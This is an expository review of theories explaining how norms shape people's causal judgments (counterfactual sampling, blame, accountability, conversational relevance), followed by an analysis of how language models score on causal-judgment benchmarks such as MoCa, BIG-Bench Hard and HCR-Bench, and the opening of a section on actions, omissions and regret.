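The first explanation is that people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone, and that they imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) turned this idea into a measure in *Normality and actual causal strength*. Each event C has a normality P(C) between 0 and 1, which reflects both how common the event is and how well it follows rules, though they leave open how the two combine. P(C) is also the chance that C happens in any given version of the story a person imagines.

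To judge whether C caused the outcome, a person repeats three steps:

1. Imagine a version of the story, which includes C with probability P(C).
2. If this version leaves C out, keep everything else as it was and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether C was necessary.
3. If it includes C, let the other events vary and check whether the outcome still happens. This tests whether C was sufficient.

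Over many repetitions, the share of checks that C passes approaches

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Suppose Billy's forbidden climb has a normality of 0.1, Suzy's ride has a normality of 0.9, and both children get on at the same moment. If the horse breaks only under their combined weight, each child is necessary. Billy is sufficient only in versions where Suzy is also riding, so his sufficiency is 0.9, and hers is 0.1 by the same reasoning. If either child alone would break the horse, neither is necessary and each is sufficient.

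| Structure | Child | Necessity | Sufficiency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Billy (0.1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 |
| Both needed | Suzy (0.9) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Either enough | Billy (0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Either enough | Suzy (0.9) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The measure also produces causal superseding. With the stronger horse, where both Suzy and Billy are needed, Suzy's score is 0.19 when the rules forbid Billy from getting on, but would be 0.91 if they allowed him on, giving him a normality of 0.9. With the weak horse, where either is enough, her score is 0.9 whether or not Billy is allowed on. Older measures don't fit all of these patterns. Spellman's, based on changes in probability, gives Billy 0.81 and Suzy 0.01 with the stronger horse, but 0.09 each with the weak one.

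The measure devised by Icard and colleagues predicts that when either of two events is enough to cause an outcome, an event seems less of a cause if it violates a norm. Nobody had tested this prediction when they devised the measure. They gave 426 people stories in which Billy either broke a rule or followed it, and another 370 people stories in which an event was either likely or unlikely. The table shows how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Billy or the event caused the outcome.

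| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Billy breaks the rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |

The predicted reversal appeared for both kinds of norm. A further prediction is that one person's violation matters more when the other has also broken a norm. If Suzy is also forbidden to ride (0.1), forbidding Billy raises his score from 0.19 to 0.91, but if she is allowed, it raises it only from 0.91 to 0.99. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) found this interaction with moral norms in a sample of 1,000 and with norms about how machines should work in a sample of 3,000.

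The measure predicts the size of the changes less well. With the values above, forbidding Billy lowers Suzy's score by 0.72 and raises Billy's by only 0.08. In Kominsky and colleagues' stories about bookends and deleted emails, the two changes were about equal. The formula gives equal changes only if Suzy's normality is 0.5, which seems low for someone doing what she is supposed to do. However, Icard and colleagues claim to predict only the direction of each change.

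### Correlation across imagined worlds

Icard and colleagues' measure uses two kinds of imagining, one that keeps the rest of the story fixed and one that lets it vary. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, use only one. In their model, people imagine versions of events that are likely but also close to what happened. An event seems like a cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across these versions. (The full model is more complicated when something else influences both the event and the outcome.)

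For each event, people keep what actually happened with probability s, and otherwise let chance decide again. An event that happened, and had a probability p of happening, therefore occurs in this share of the imagined versions:

s + (1 − s) × p

Setting s = 0.73 fits Quillien and Lucas's data best. If we treat Billy's and Suzy's normality as probabilities, Billy climbs on in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 75.7% of versions and Suzy rides in 97.3%. When both children are needed to break the horse, the correlation with the horse breaking is 0.95 for Billy and 0.28 for Suzy. When either is enough, it is 0.14 for Billy and 0.49 for Suzy. The models therefore agree on which child seems more of a cause in each case, and both fit the data from most earlier experiments well.

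To separate the two measures, Quillien and Lucas designed games with more than two causes. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins by getting at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player gets four coloured balls. Three would have been enough, so no single draw was necessary, and Icard and colleagues' measure is higher for the likely draws. The correlation is higher for the unlikely draws, because the two urns with mostly coloured balls usually supply two, and winning then depends on the other urns. The 37 participants rated the unlikely draws as more causal than the likely ones (6.45 versus 5.35 on a nine-point scale).

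A larger experiment used three urns of 20 balls, containing 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. The player needed two coloured balls and drew three. Icard and colleagues' measure ranks the draw from the third urn highest, but the 191 participants in the main analysis rated it lowest, at 5.12, compared with 5.52 for the first urn and 6.52 for the middle one. In another version, the player drew a black ball from the third urn, and participants rated the draw from the first urn above the middle one, at 7.65 compared with 6.36. The odds were the same in both versions, so people seem to consider what actually happened as well as what was likely.

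Not all the evidence favours the correlation. In a third game, where the player needed one ball of each of two colours, Icard and colleagues' measure correlated at 0.98 with the average ratings and Quillien and Lucas's at 0.80. But there were only five averages, and the two measures fit the individual ratings about equally well. Quillien and Lucas also tested only one way of calculating necessity and sufficiency, although Icard and colleagues had allowed for others.

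Both models predict that an event can affect causal ratings even if it played no part in producing the outcome. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* with a story set in a bar. Mike accidentally knocks a bottle, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack away, so the bottle falls and spills. Peter's push makes a difference only if Jack would have caught the bottle. When Jack was a skilled juggler and the bottle was within easy reach, people's average agreement that each man caused the spill, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 for Mike and 0.60 for Peter. When Jack was slow and the bottle was hard to reach, the ratings were 0.80 for Mike and 0.53 for Peter.

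A second experiment, with 2,086 people and five new stories, found a difference in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker and the results varied by story. Both experiments' results are hard to explain if people look only at what physically produced the spill. Theories based on blame have less trouble with them, because pushing away someone who was about to save the bottle does more harm.

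### Does morality change what people imagine?

Icard and colleagues did not directly test whether people imagine permitted actions more often than forbidden ones, but there is some separate evidence for this assumption. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, asked people whether various events were possible. People called immoral actions impossible more often when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. The same happened with irrational actions, though less strongly. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the moral effect, but setting the stories in a war did not change it in the way they had expected.

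People therefore seem to leave out some wrong actions when they first think about what could happen. If so, someone who replays the merry-go-round story is likely to imagine Billy staying off the horse. But judging whether an action is possible differs from judging whether it caused something, so this supports only one step of the explanation.

Some findings also fit the explanation badly. In Sytsma and colleagues' pen stories, people rated a character who habitually took pens as more of a cause than one who rarely did. Since a habit makes an action more normal, both models seem to predict the opposite. The formulas also have no separate term for what a person knew or intended, though both affect causal judgments.

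### Blaming first

In *Culpable Causation* (1992), the psychologist Mark Alicke described a driver who speeds home and crashes into another car. In one version he is rushing to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other he is rushing to hide a vial of cocaine. People were more likely to name the driver as the main cause of the crash when he was hiding cocaine, although his reason for speeding did not affect how the cars collided.

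According to Alicke's theory of culpable control, people react to a person's motives and character and to the harm done, which makes them want to blame someone. They then interpret the evidence about causation, intention and foresight in ways that justify the blame. On this theory, people call Billy the cause partly because they already disapprove of him.

Some of the evidence for counterfactual sampling also suggests a role for blame. Icard and colleagues used stories in which both events were needed for the outcome. Rule-breaking raised causal ratings least in the story with a good outcome, where a car starts. The researchers suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good. They accept that such motives could operate alongside counterfactual thinking.

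The reversal is the hardest finding for Alicke's theory to explain. The rule-breaker has done something worse than the other person, so a wish to blame him should raise his rating in both structures. Norm effects also appear where there is nobody to blame, as in the experiments with colliding balls. Henne and colleagues add that people show the effect before the outcome happens, when there is no harm to react to yet. This argument is weaker because people could already be anticipating whom they will blame, a possibility Henne and colleagues acknowledge.

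The case of the speeding driver also doesn't clearly favour blame over counterfactual sampling. Someone who disapproves of the driver's errand may find it easier to imagine him not making it, so sampling could produce the same answers. A better test would add a second speeding driver who hits the same car at the same moment, hard enough to do all the damage alone. The cocaine should still make the first driver seem more of a cause if people's ratings come from blame, but less of one if they come from sampling.

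### Taking "cause" to mean "accountable"

"Did the professor cause the problem?" could be a question about what happened to the pens or about who is accountable for it. Samland and Waldmann (2015), in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, suggest that participants in norm experiments may be answering the question about accountability. If so, the norm effect should disappear when the task draws attention to the causal mechanism. In their first experiment, participants learned about the causes one case at a time, and norms no longer influenced their causal judgments. Danks, Rose and Machery (2014), in *Demoralizing Causation*, also report that moral considerations don't influence some kinds of causal thinking.

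But learning from many cases may also change the question people answer. After seeing an event repeatedly followed by an outcome, they may judge whether events of that kind usually produce it, which concerns a general law. The norm effect concerns actual causes, meaning what caused a particular outcome, so its absence from a learning task doesn't show that people misunderstand the question in a story about a single event.

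Sytsma and colleagues propose a related view, that the ordinary idea of causing something is itself close to the idea of being responsible for it. They don't think people misread the question. Their view would explain why a habit of taking pens makes someone seem more of a cause, since people may hold a repeat offender more responsible. *Following the FAD* reports that people's answers to several versions of a simple story don't fit Halpern and Pearl's theory, or two others that add information about what is normal. It argues that the responsibility view could bring those two into line with people's answers.

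The best evidence for the accountability explanation concerns what the agent knew. Samland, Josephs and colleagues found in *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge* (2016) that adults did not single out the pen-taking hedgehog as the cause if it didn't know the rule, which gave it a good excuse even though it had still taken its five pens.

Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado (2021) argued that what people know when they act also explains some effects of unusual behaviour on causal judgments. Suppose one employee runs a machine every morning and another runs one only today, and the two machines together blow a fuse. The second employee can predict what the first will do, so is better able to foresee the blown fuse. When Kirfel and Lagnado removed this advantage, people no longer rated the person who acted unusually as more of a cause than the other.

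Quillien and Lucas reply that counterfactuals can explain why knowledge matters. Their example is a boy who breaks a vase by kicking a ball. If he meant to hit the vase, he would still have hit it had it stood slightly to the left, because he would have adjusted his aim. If he didn't realise that the kick would break the vase, we can easily imagine him acting differently had he known, so the link between his kick and the vase breaking is weaker across the situations we imagine. This is a plausible extension of their theory, but the experiments that support their model didn't test it, because they used urns and flippers rather than agents whose knowledge could vary.

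Like blame, accountability does not easily explain the reversal, since we would normally hold a rule-breaker more accountable than someone who follows the rules. It also doesn't apply to an unlikely roll of the dice. Samland and Waldmann have argued for explaining the effects of rules and probabilities separately, but both explanations would then have to produce the same reversal. Icard and colleagues see an advantage in their account because a single mechanism produces both effects.

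### Mentioning what the listener needs to know

The last explanation is that norms affect which cause people choose to mention in conversation and have little to do with how they think about causation. When a friend asks why a forest burned, "because there was oxygen" is true but unhelpful, because the friend already knows about oxygen and probably wants to know what was different that day. David Lewis's refusal to discuss how people choose "the" cause fits this explanation, which other philosophers have developed in terms of conversational relevance.

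Listeners seem to draw conclusions from which cause a speaker names. Ozdemir and Walker cite research in which people used the cause mentioned in an explanation to infer which events were normal, or whether all of them were necessary for the outcome. A speaker who knows this can convey this information by naming one cause.

Icard and colleagues object that an account based on conversation would predict either that abnormal events always seem more of a cause or that norms make no difference. This may be hasty, because a speaker could in principle mention the abnormal event when both events are needed and the normal one when either is enough, if that tells the listener most about how the outcome came about. But a defender of this account would have to explain why the normal event is more informative when either is enough. The natural answer is that it would usually have produced the outcome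 without the other, which is a claim about counterfactuals. The conversational account would then add to the first explanation rather than replace it.

The account also has to explain how people rate sentences they did not choose themselves. In Icard and colleagues' experiments, participants read the sentence "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" and rated how much they agreed. They may still have judged how appropriate the sentence would be in conversation, but the account makes few definite predictions about such ratings unless it specifies what the imagined listener wants to know.

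### What is at stake

Suppose the emails in Kominsky and colleagues' story were lost in a real office. The manager asks staff how much Suzy caused the loss, and they rate her as less of a cause because Billy was forbidden to use the computer.

If counterfactual sampling explains people's answers, then people are judging causes competently, and norms are part of how such judgments work. Quillien and Lucas argue that choosing causes this way helps people identify causes that would produce the same outcome in similar situations, and decide where to intervene. Their argument is easier to accept for statistical norms than for rules. Imagining that people will obey the rules is a poor way to predict what they will do, although it can help in deciding whose behaviour to change.

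If the wish to blame Billy comes first, the lower rating for Suzy is a bias. The manager could try to avoid it by asking what caused the loss before telling anyone who had permission. If the staff took the question to be about accountability, their answers may be sensible, but the manager still doesn't know what they think caused the loss and needs to ask about cause and accountability separately. That would be difficult if Sytsma and colleagues are right that the everyday word "cause" already includes the idea of responsibility. If the conversational explanation is right, the answers show what the staff think the manager wants to know about. Whether a language model should reproduce the norm effect depends partly on which of these explanations is right.

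## Language models on the same causal stories

Researchers have scored language models on four collections of causal stories, all built from vignettes that psychologists first gave to people. The collections overlap, so a model that does badly on two of them may be failing on the same stories. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* took most of its causal stories from MoCa, some MoCa stories also appear in the older BIG-Bench Hard, and HCR-Bench consists of BIG-Bench Hard stories and rewritten versions of them.

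### MoCa's 144 stories

MoCa, the 2023 collection that includes the merry-go-round story, tested models that are now of mainly historical interest. Nie and colleagues took its 144 causal stories from 20 papers, and two experts tagged them for six factors:

- whether the outcome needed all of the events or any one of them
- whether the person knew about breaking a norm
- whether the norm was statistical or prescriptive
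- whether the event was normal
- whether it was an action or an omission
- whether it came early or late

Based on people's answers, 48 of the stories count as "yes", 50 as "no" and 46 as ambiguous. A program that always answered "no" would agree with people on 34.7% of the stories. GPT-4 had the highest agreement, at 43.1%. That is low, but the scoring is harsh, because someone who answered only yes or no would miss all the ambiguous stories and could not score above 68.1%. If that person sided with the majority on 80% of the other stories, they would score 54%.

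| Model | What the researchers used | Three-way agreement | Ranking of clear stories | Average distance from people's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | Probabilities | 36.8% | 0.51 | 37 points |
| text-davinci-002 | Probabilities | 37.8% | 0.61 | 31 points |
| text-davinci-003 | Probabilities | 41.3% | 0.67 | 41 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Written answers | 35.4% | 0.51 | 45 points |
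| Claude-v1 | Written answers | 36.1% | 0.57 | 34 points |
| GPT-4 | Written answers | 43.1% | 0.61 | 44 points |

The ranking score is the chance that a model leaned further towards "yes" on a story where people said yes than on one where they said no. It leaves out the ambiguous stories, and guessing scores 0.50. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did hardly better than guessing. The agreement scores have margins of error of about six points, and scores based on probabilities can't be compared with scores based on written answers, so GPT-4's lead over text-davinci-003 means little.

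Nie and colleagues conclude that larger models generally agree with people more, but the evidence from the causal stories is weak. Text-davinci-002, which is much larger than text-curie-001, was better at ranking the clear stories, but its agreement with people was only one point higher.

Training on human preferences had mixed effects. Text-davinci-003 had this training and text-davinci-002 did not. The newer model agreed with people more often and ranked the clear stories better, but its probabilities were further from the share of people who said yes. It probably gave more extreme probabilities, which helps on clear stories but hurts on stories that divide people.

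The researchers also had a program search for a better prompt for text-davinci-003. The best one it found gave 40.6% agreement, slightly less than the original prompt, so poor wording doesn't seem to explain the low score.

### How norms affected the answers

On average, people said yes about 25 percentage points more often when the event was abnormal. The effect was larger for text-davinci-003. Three smaller models (text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and Alpaca-7B) did not favour abnormal events. Nie and colleagues suggest that these models could not identify the norm in the story and then work out which event broke it.

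People also said yes more often in stories about rules than in stories about what usually happens. GPT-4, Claude-v1 and text-davinci-002 showed the same tendency, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT tended strongly to say yes in the stories about what usually happens. Those two models had preference training, but GPT-4 and Claude-v1 did too, which means preference training doesn't always produce this reversal.

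However, leaning the same way as people on this factor is weak evidence that a model judges as they do. Text-curie-001 and Alpaca-7B also leaned towards yes in stories about rules, even though their answers didn't depend on whether the event was abnormal. A model can evidently show this pattern even if its answers don't depend on whether anyone broke the rule.

Some disagreements could be misreadings. To check, the researchers took ten causal stories that each of four models had got "wrong", asked the model to explain its answers, and looked for errors about the facts. Text-curie-001 made such errors in eight of its ten explanations, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5-turbo in two each, and GPT-4 in none. GPT-4 seems to have understood the stories but judged them differently from people. But ten stories is a small sample, and a model's explanation after the fact may not reflect how it reached its answer.

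In a separate task, Nie and colleagues showed models some labelled examples and asked them to identify the factors in other stories. Text-davinci-002 labelled the causal factors correctly 85.5% of the time, though its verdicts agreed with people's on only 37.8% of the stories. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because most factors have only two values and guessing would often be right. Still, the model may often recognise the factors that influence people but weigh them differently in its verdicts. If so, it might help to tell a model how to combine the factors, as HCR-Reasoner (described below) does.

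### Causation and intention in BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks that Suzgun and colleagues published in 2023. One task, causal judgment, has 187 yes/no questions about short stories and asks models to answer as people would. Individual people agree with the majority answer 69.6% of the time on average, though the best-performing person scored 100%. The average is low mainly because the majority answer counts as correct even when people split 51–49.

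The task's name is slightly misleading, because 46 of the questions ask whether someone did something intentionally. They include the story of the company boss who harms the environment for profit. Zhang and colleagues scored these questions separately from the 141 about causation and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Model | Causation | Intention | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 85.2% | 62.4% |
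| GPT-4 | 62.5% | 80.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3% | 80.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9% | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5% | 77.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 73.0% | 68.7% |

Four of the six models come within a point of the human average on the whole task, but all six do worse on causation than on intention. GPT-4o had the best score on intention and the worst on causation, where it was only slightly better than chance. The human average covers both kinds of question, so we can't tell whether people also find intention easier to agree on. The boss story and reports of how people answer it may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

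Some of the questions are faulty. Zhang and colleagues dropped eight of the causation questions for repeating others or leaving out something essential. In one, Billy and Suzy arrive at work at nine. The question is whether Billy set off the motion detector, but the story never mentions one. The listed answer is "no", which a model could get by guessing or by remembering the original story.

### Ambiguous stories, and necessary and sufficient causes

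The causal task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) has 200 questions. Of these, 142 use MoCa stories, with "ambiguous" as a third possible answer. The other 58 are about necessary and sufficient causes.

Reasoning models did no better overall than ordinary ones. GPT-4o scored 54.0%, o3-mini 54.0% and DeepSeek-R1 54.5%, where guessing would score 38%. On another task in the same collection, counting objects in a long list, o3-mini did far better than GPT-4o, scoring 90% against 6.5%. Google's Gemma 3 models improved a little with size, from 46.0% with 4 billion parameters to 51.5% with 27 billion. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 52.0%, did no better than the smaller Flash-Lite.

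On the 142 MoCa questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 10 of the 48 "yes" stories wrong, 24 of the 49 "no" stories, and 44 of the 45 ambiguous ones. It was right on 65% of the unambiguous stories, similar to the causation scores on BIG-Bench Hard. Only 25 people judged each story, so chance decides some of the "ambiguous" labels, and even a perfect predictor of public opinion would lose points.

In one of the ambiguous stories, Billy and Suzy both arrive at nine, and either of them alone would have set off the motion detector. Of the 25 people, 15 said that Billy caused it to go off. Gemini correctly answered "ambiguous", but its reasoning did not mention how people would vote. The reasoning applied the but-for test, noting that the detector would have gone off without Billy, and then hedged by concluding that no one could say for certain that he was the cause.

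In another story, a group of students cheat on a biology exam, and John Granger, who lives on the same dormitory floor, refuses. He gets the last A, and the student just below him misses the grade she needs for medical school. Most people said that Granger did not cause her to miss it. Gemini's answer was that he did, but the reason it gave, that the cheating had probably changed the grades, is a reason to name the other students as the cause.

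*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* also uses a version of the story about deleted emails to argue that Gemini overlooks norms. In this version, Zoe logs in against the rules and Alice logs in with permission. Gemini answered that Alice caused the deletion. According to the commentary, people tend to say that she did not, but the benchmark's label for this story is "yes", so Gemini agreed with the majority. People rate someone like Alice as less of a cause when the other person breaks a rule, but that doesn't mean that most will answer "no" when asked whether she caused the outcome.

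The 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes come from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) by Kıcıman and colleagues. Their right answers don't depend on a vote, because they follow from definitions. A necessary cause passes the but-for test, and a sufficient cause brings about the outcome whatever else happens. Kıcıman and colleagues built 30 of the questions from 15 scenarios that philosophers had used to criticise definitions of causation. Since these scenarios could have been in the models' training data, they wrote 28 more questions by moving the scenarios to a chemistry laboratory, with reagents and crystals in place of people and windows.

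Three experts checked all 58 questions for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* and changed the answers to six. In one of the six, Alice and Bob both order Carol to shoot at the left window, and Alice's orders override Bob's. The original key listed Alice as a necessary cause of the window breaking. But Carol would have fired on Bob's order alone, so the corrected answer is "no". A model that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong under the old key.

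On the corrected questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about 24 of 30 necessary causes and 17 of 28 sufficient ones. Its answers usually gave the correct definitions and addressed what would have happened otherwise, but they got some of the causal links in the stories wrong. In one story, flowers die in hot weather unless someone waters them, but Gemini's answer treated them as likely to die even with water.

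### Rewritten stories and reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues built HCR-Bench (2025) to get more causation questions than BIG-Bench Hard provides. They started with the 133 they had kept and made 30 more by asking about a different event in the same story. GPT-4o then rewrote the stories for 155 of these 163 questions six times each, which brought the total to 1,093. Each rewritten story has a new setting and details but is meant to keep the causal structure, norms and intentions of the original. Some leave out helpful sentences, such as a statement that a machine will short-circuit only if two wires touch the battery at the same time. The developers have since revised HCR-Bench.

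Without extra help, seven ordinary models scored between 58.7% (GPT-4o) and 64.9% (Qwen2.5-72B). Four people who each answered a sample of 100 questions scored 60%, 66%, 68% and 69%, an average of 65.75%. With so few questions and people, the human average could easily be off by several points, so the better models may be as good as people at this task.

But the task no longer measures whether a model agrees with most people about the story it is given. The correct answer to each rewritten story is the one most people gave to the original, and nobody collected new human answers. A new setting can change people's answers even if the structure stays the same, for example because the rule someone breaks seems more or less serious. A model that disagrees with the answer key may therefore still agree with most readers of the new story.

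The reasoning models did worst. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.1% and QwQ-32B 55.0%, while a program that always said yes would have scored 53.8%. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company as R1, scored 63.5%. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step raised some scores and lowered others, always by less than three points.

One possible explanation is that models that reason at length are more likely to apply the but-for test and stop there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in the story described below. But Zhang and colleagues published only a few examples of the models' reasoning, and none from R1 or QwQ. The instructions may also matter. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, where the prompt explicitly asks what most people would say, R1 did as well as the best ordinary model.

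### A written procedure for causal judgment

In Zhang and colleagues' method, HCR-Reasoner, the model records the features of each event and a fixed procedure computes the answer. The model records timing, norms and intentions, and also judges whether each event was an actual cause on Halpern and Pearl's definition, whether it was necessary and whether it was sufficient. An event counts as intended only if someone knowingly did something with a foreseeable bad result. The table shows the rules.

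| Type of event | Answer |
|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Yes |
| Neither an actual cause nor sufficient | No |
| Sufficient but not necessary | If the sufficient events happened at different times, yes only for the earliest. If they happened together, yes if no other event was more responsible, judging by norms and intentions. |
| An actual cause but not sufficient | Yes if it broke a norm or was intended. Otherwise, yes only if the model judges it the most responsible event, based on when it happened. |

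Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a story about two gardeners. Tom tells Alex and Benni to use only one brand of fertiliser, because mixing chemicals can damage plants. Alex pours the fertiliser into a blue can but mistakenly tells Benni that it is in the green one, which holds a different chemical that Tom had forgotten about. The plants that get both chemicals dry out. The question is whether Benni caused this, and the human answer is "no".

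Without the procedure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered yes. It noted that Benni had been misinformed, but argued that the plants would have survived if he hadn't used the green can. It gave the same answer when asked to think step by step and when given three worked examples.

With the procedure, Claude listed six events and judged three of them to be necessary: Alex telling Benni about the green can, Benni using the green can, and Alex using the blue can. None was sufficient, because the damage required both chemicals. Claude also found that Benni had broken no norm, since he did what Alex told him, and had not knowingly caused harm. The answer therefore depended on whether Benni was the most responsible. Claude judged that he was not, because Alex's mistake came first, so the procedure returned "no".

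The procedure improved every model's score on HCR-Bench. The next table shows how the scores of seven models changed as Zhang and colleagues added each stage.

| Model | On its own | Lists events | Also judges their features | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 62.3% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 58.8% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
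| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 58.3% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 67.2% |

For most of these models, nearly all the improvement came from the rules. GPT-4o did no better after identifying the norms and intentions in a story, but nearly ten points better when fixed rules combined them. This fits the MoCa result that a model could label the factors without weighting them as people do. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which improved before the rules were added and gained little or nothing from them.

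### Do the rules match people's judgments?

HCR-Bench is not a neutral test of HCR-Reasoner. Zhang and colleagues applied the method's own rules to the listed features of all 930 rewritten stories and confirmed that the rules gave the listed answers. A model that used these rules and identified the listed features correctly would therefore get a perfect score on 85% of the benchmark, whether or not the rules describe how people judge. The benchmark can reveal mistakes in identifying features but not in the rules themselves.

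The BIG-Bench Hard results are better evidence, because those answers come from people who read the same stories. The procedure raised scores on the causation questions from 62.5% to 74.6% for GPT-4, from 54.9% to 70.5% for GPT-4o, and by three to six points for the other four models. These gains are about as large as those on HCR-Bench, so the circular check doesn't seem to have inflated the HCR-Bench gains much. However, Zhang and colleagues had studied and annotated these stories too. A stricter test would use stories and human answers that nobody had seen when writing the rules.

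HCR-Reasoner's rule for simultaneous events conflicts with the reversal that Icard and colleagues found, in which breaking a norm makes someone seem less of a cause when either event alone is enough for the outcome. The rule compares how responsible the two events are, and breaking a norm counts towards responsibility. If Billy and Suzy arrive together and only Billy was told to stay away, the rule favours answering "yes" to whether Billy caused the outcome and "no" to whether Suzy did.

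The model doesn't always apply the rule as written. In one published example, Billy is told not to come and Suzy is told to come. The model judged them equally responsible, and the answer was "yes". In another, Drew, Kylie and Oliver all buy coffee on the same day, and any one purchase is enough for the shop to make a profit. The model found Drew, who doesn't usually buy coffee on Tuesdays, no more responsible than the others, and the answer was "no". A tie means "yes" under the written rule, so Drew should have counted as a cause too.

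The model also treats time inconsistently. In one example, a man slips and knocks over a lamp, which breaks a water pipe. The model judged his slip more responsible than earlier events because it came later and was closer to the damage. In the story about Alice and Zoe's logins, it judged Zoe more responsible partly because she logged in first. The rules leave this choice to the model. Where several sufficient events happen at different times, the printed algorithm picks the latest, but according to the accompanying explanation it should pick the earliest.

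Zhang and colleagues don't report how many answers each rule determines, so it is unclear how much these problems affect the scores. The problems matter more for anyone using the method to explain human judgment, because it can give the same answer as people for different reasons.

### Newer results

Searches turned up no scores on any of the four collections for the leading models of late 2026. The newest results are for small models. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026) gave three of them the BIG-Bench Hard questions, including those about intention. Answering directly, gpt-4.1-nano scored 61.5%, Llama3.2-3b 52.4% and Qwen2.5-3b 49.2%.

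The two weaker models scored near 50% because they answered "no" to almost every question, and "no" is correct for about half of them. Their error rates imply that Llama3.2-3b answered "yes" to only about 14 of the 187 questions and Qwen2.5-3b to about 16.

Sarhan and colleagues then had the models summarise each story from three points of view, while another model criticised the summaries for up to four rounds. This raised the scores by two to seven points. They compared this method only with direct answers, so the improvement could come from the extra computation rather than the three viewpoints.

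Gemini 2.0 Flash made the opposite mistake on the clear stories in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, where it wrongly answered "yes" more often than it wrongly answered "no". Zhao and colleagues also describe both tendencies in their survey of research on causes in text. GPT models often report a causal link between two events where there is none, perhaps because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models often answer that the text gives too little information to infer a link, even when it gives enough. A model with either tendency can score well on a collection where the correct answer is mostly the one it tends to give, which is a good reason to report errors on "yes" and "no" stories separately.

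The word "cause" may add to the mismatch. In experiments by Phillip Wolff, people chose between descriptions with a direct verb, as in "Sara opened the door", and with "caused", as in "Sara caused the door to open". They chose the direct verb 58% of the time when someone acted directly on an object, and "caused" about 85% of the time when something came in between, such as another person or a mechanism. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did not reproduce this pattern. Nearly every question in the four collections asks whether someone "caused" something. That wording can suggest an indirect link to people, and a model that misses the suggestion may be answering a slightly different question than people are.

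## Actions and omissions

An omission means not doing something, such as leaving a plant unwatered. When an action and an omission in a story have the same result, people tend to expect more regret over the action, call it a cause more readily, and judge it more harshly if the result is harmful. Psychologists use "action effect" for both the difference in regret and the difference in causal judgment, and "omission bias" for the difference in moral judgment. These differences don't always occur together, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

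### Regret

The classic example of the action effect is Kahneman and Tversky's 1982 story about two investors. Mr. Paul owns stock A and decides not to switch to stock B. Mr. George owns stock B and switches to A. Both learn that B would have made them more money. They hold the same stock and have missed the same gain, but people reliably expect George to feel more regret. According to norm theory, this is because it is usually easier to imagine someone not acting than to imagine an action that never took place.

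Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec (1995), in *The Experience of Regret*, argued that the pattern reverses over time. Soon after a bad outcome, people regret their actions more than their omissions. When they look back over their lives, they mostly regret things they didn't do, such as not getting more education. This is partly because people can often make up for a bad action or find some good in it, while there is no limit to the benefits they can imagine from something they never tried.

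In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026) question whether the difference is really about acting, since Paul could regret choosing to stay with A and George could regret failing to keep B. They propose that regret depends on which options had a person's attention. In their first two experiments, 52 and 98 people bet on one of 36 numbers, as in roulette. Before some bets, the screen listed a few "hot" numbers. After each loss, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they regretted choosing their number and how much they regretted not choosing the winning one.

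Regret at not choosing the winner was about 16 points higher in the first experiment and about 11 points higher in the second, even though participants had acted every time. Both kinds of regret were also about four to six points higher when an unchosen number from the list won than when there was no list, though the evidence for this from the smaller experiment was weak. Longer lists reduced both kinds of regret.

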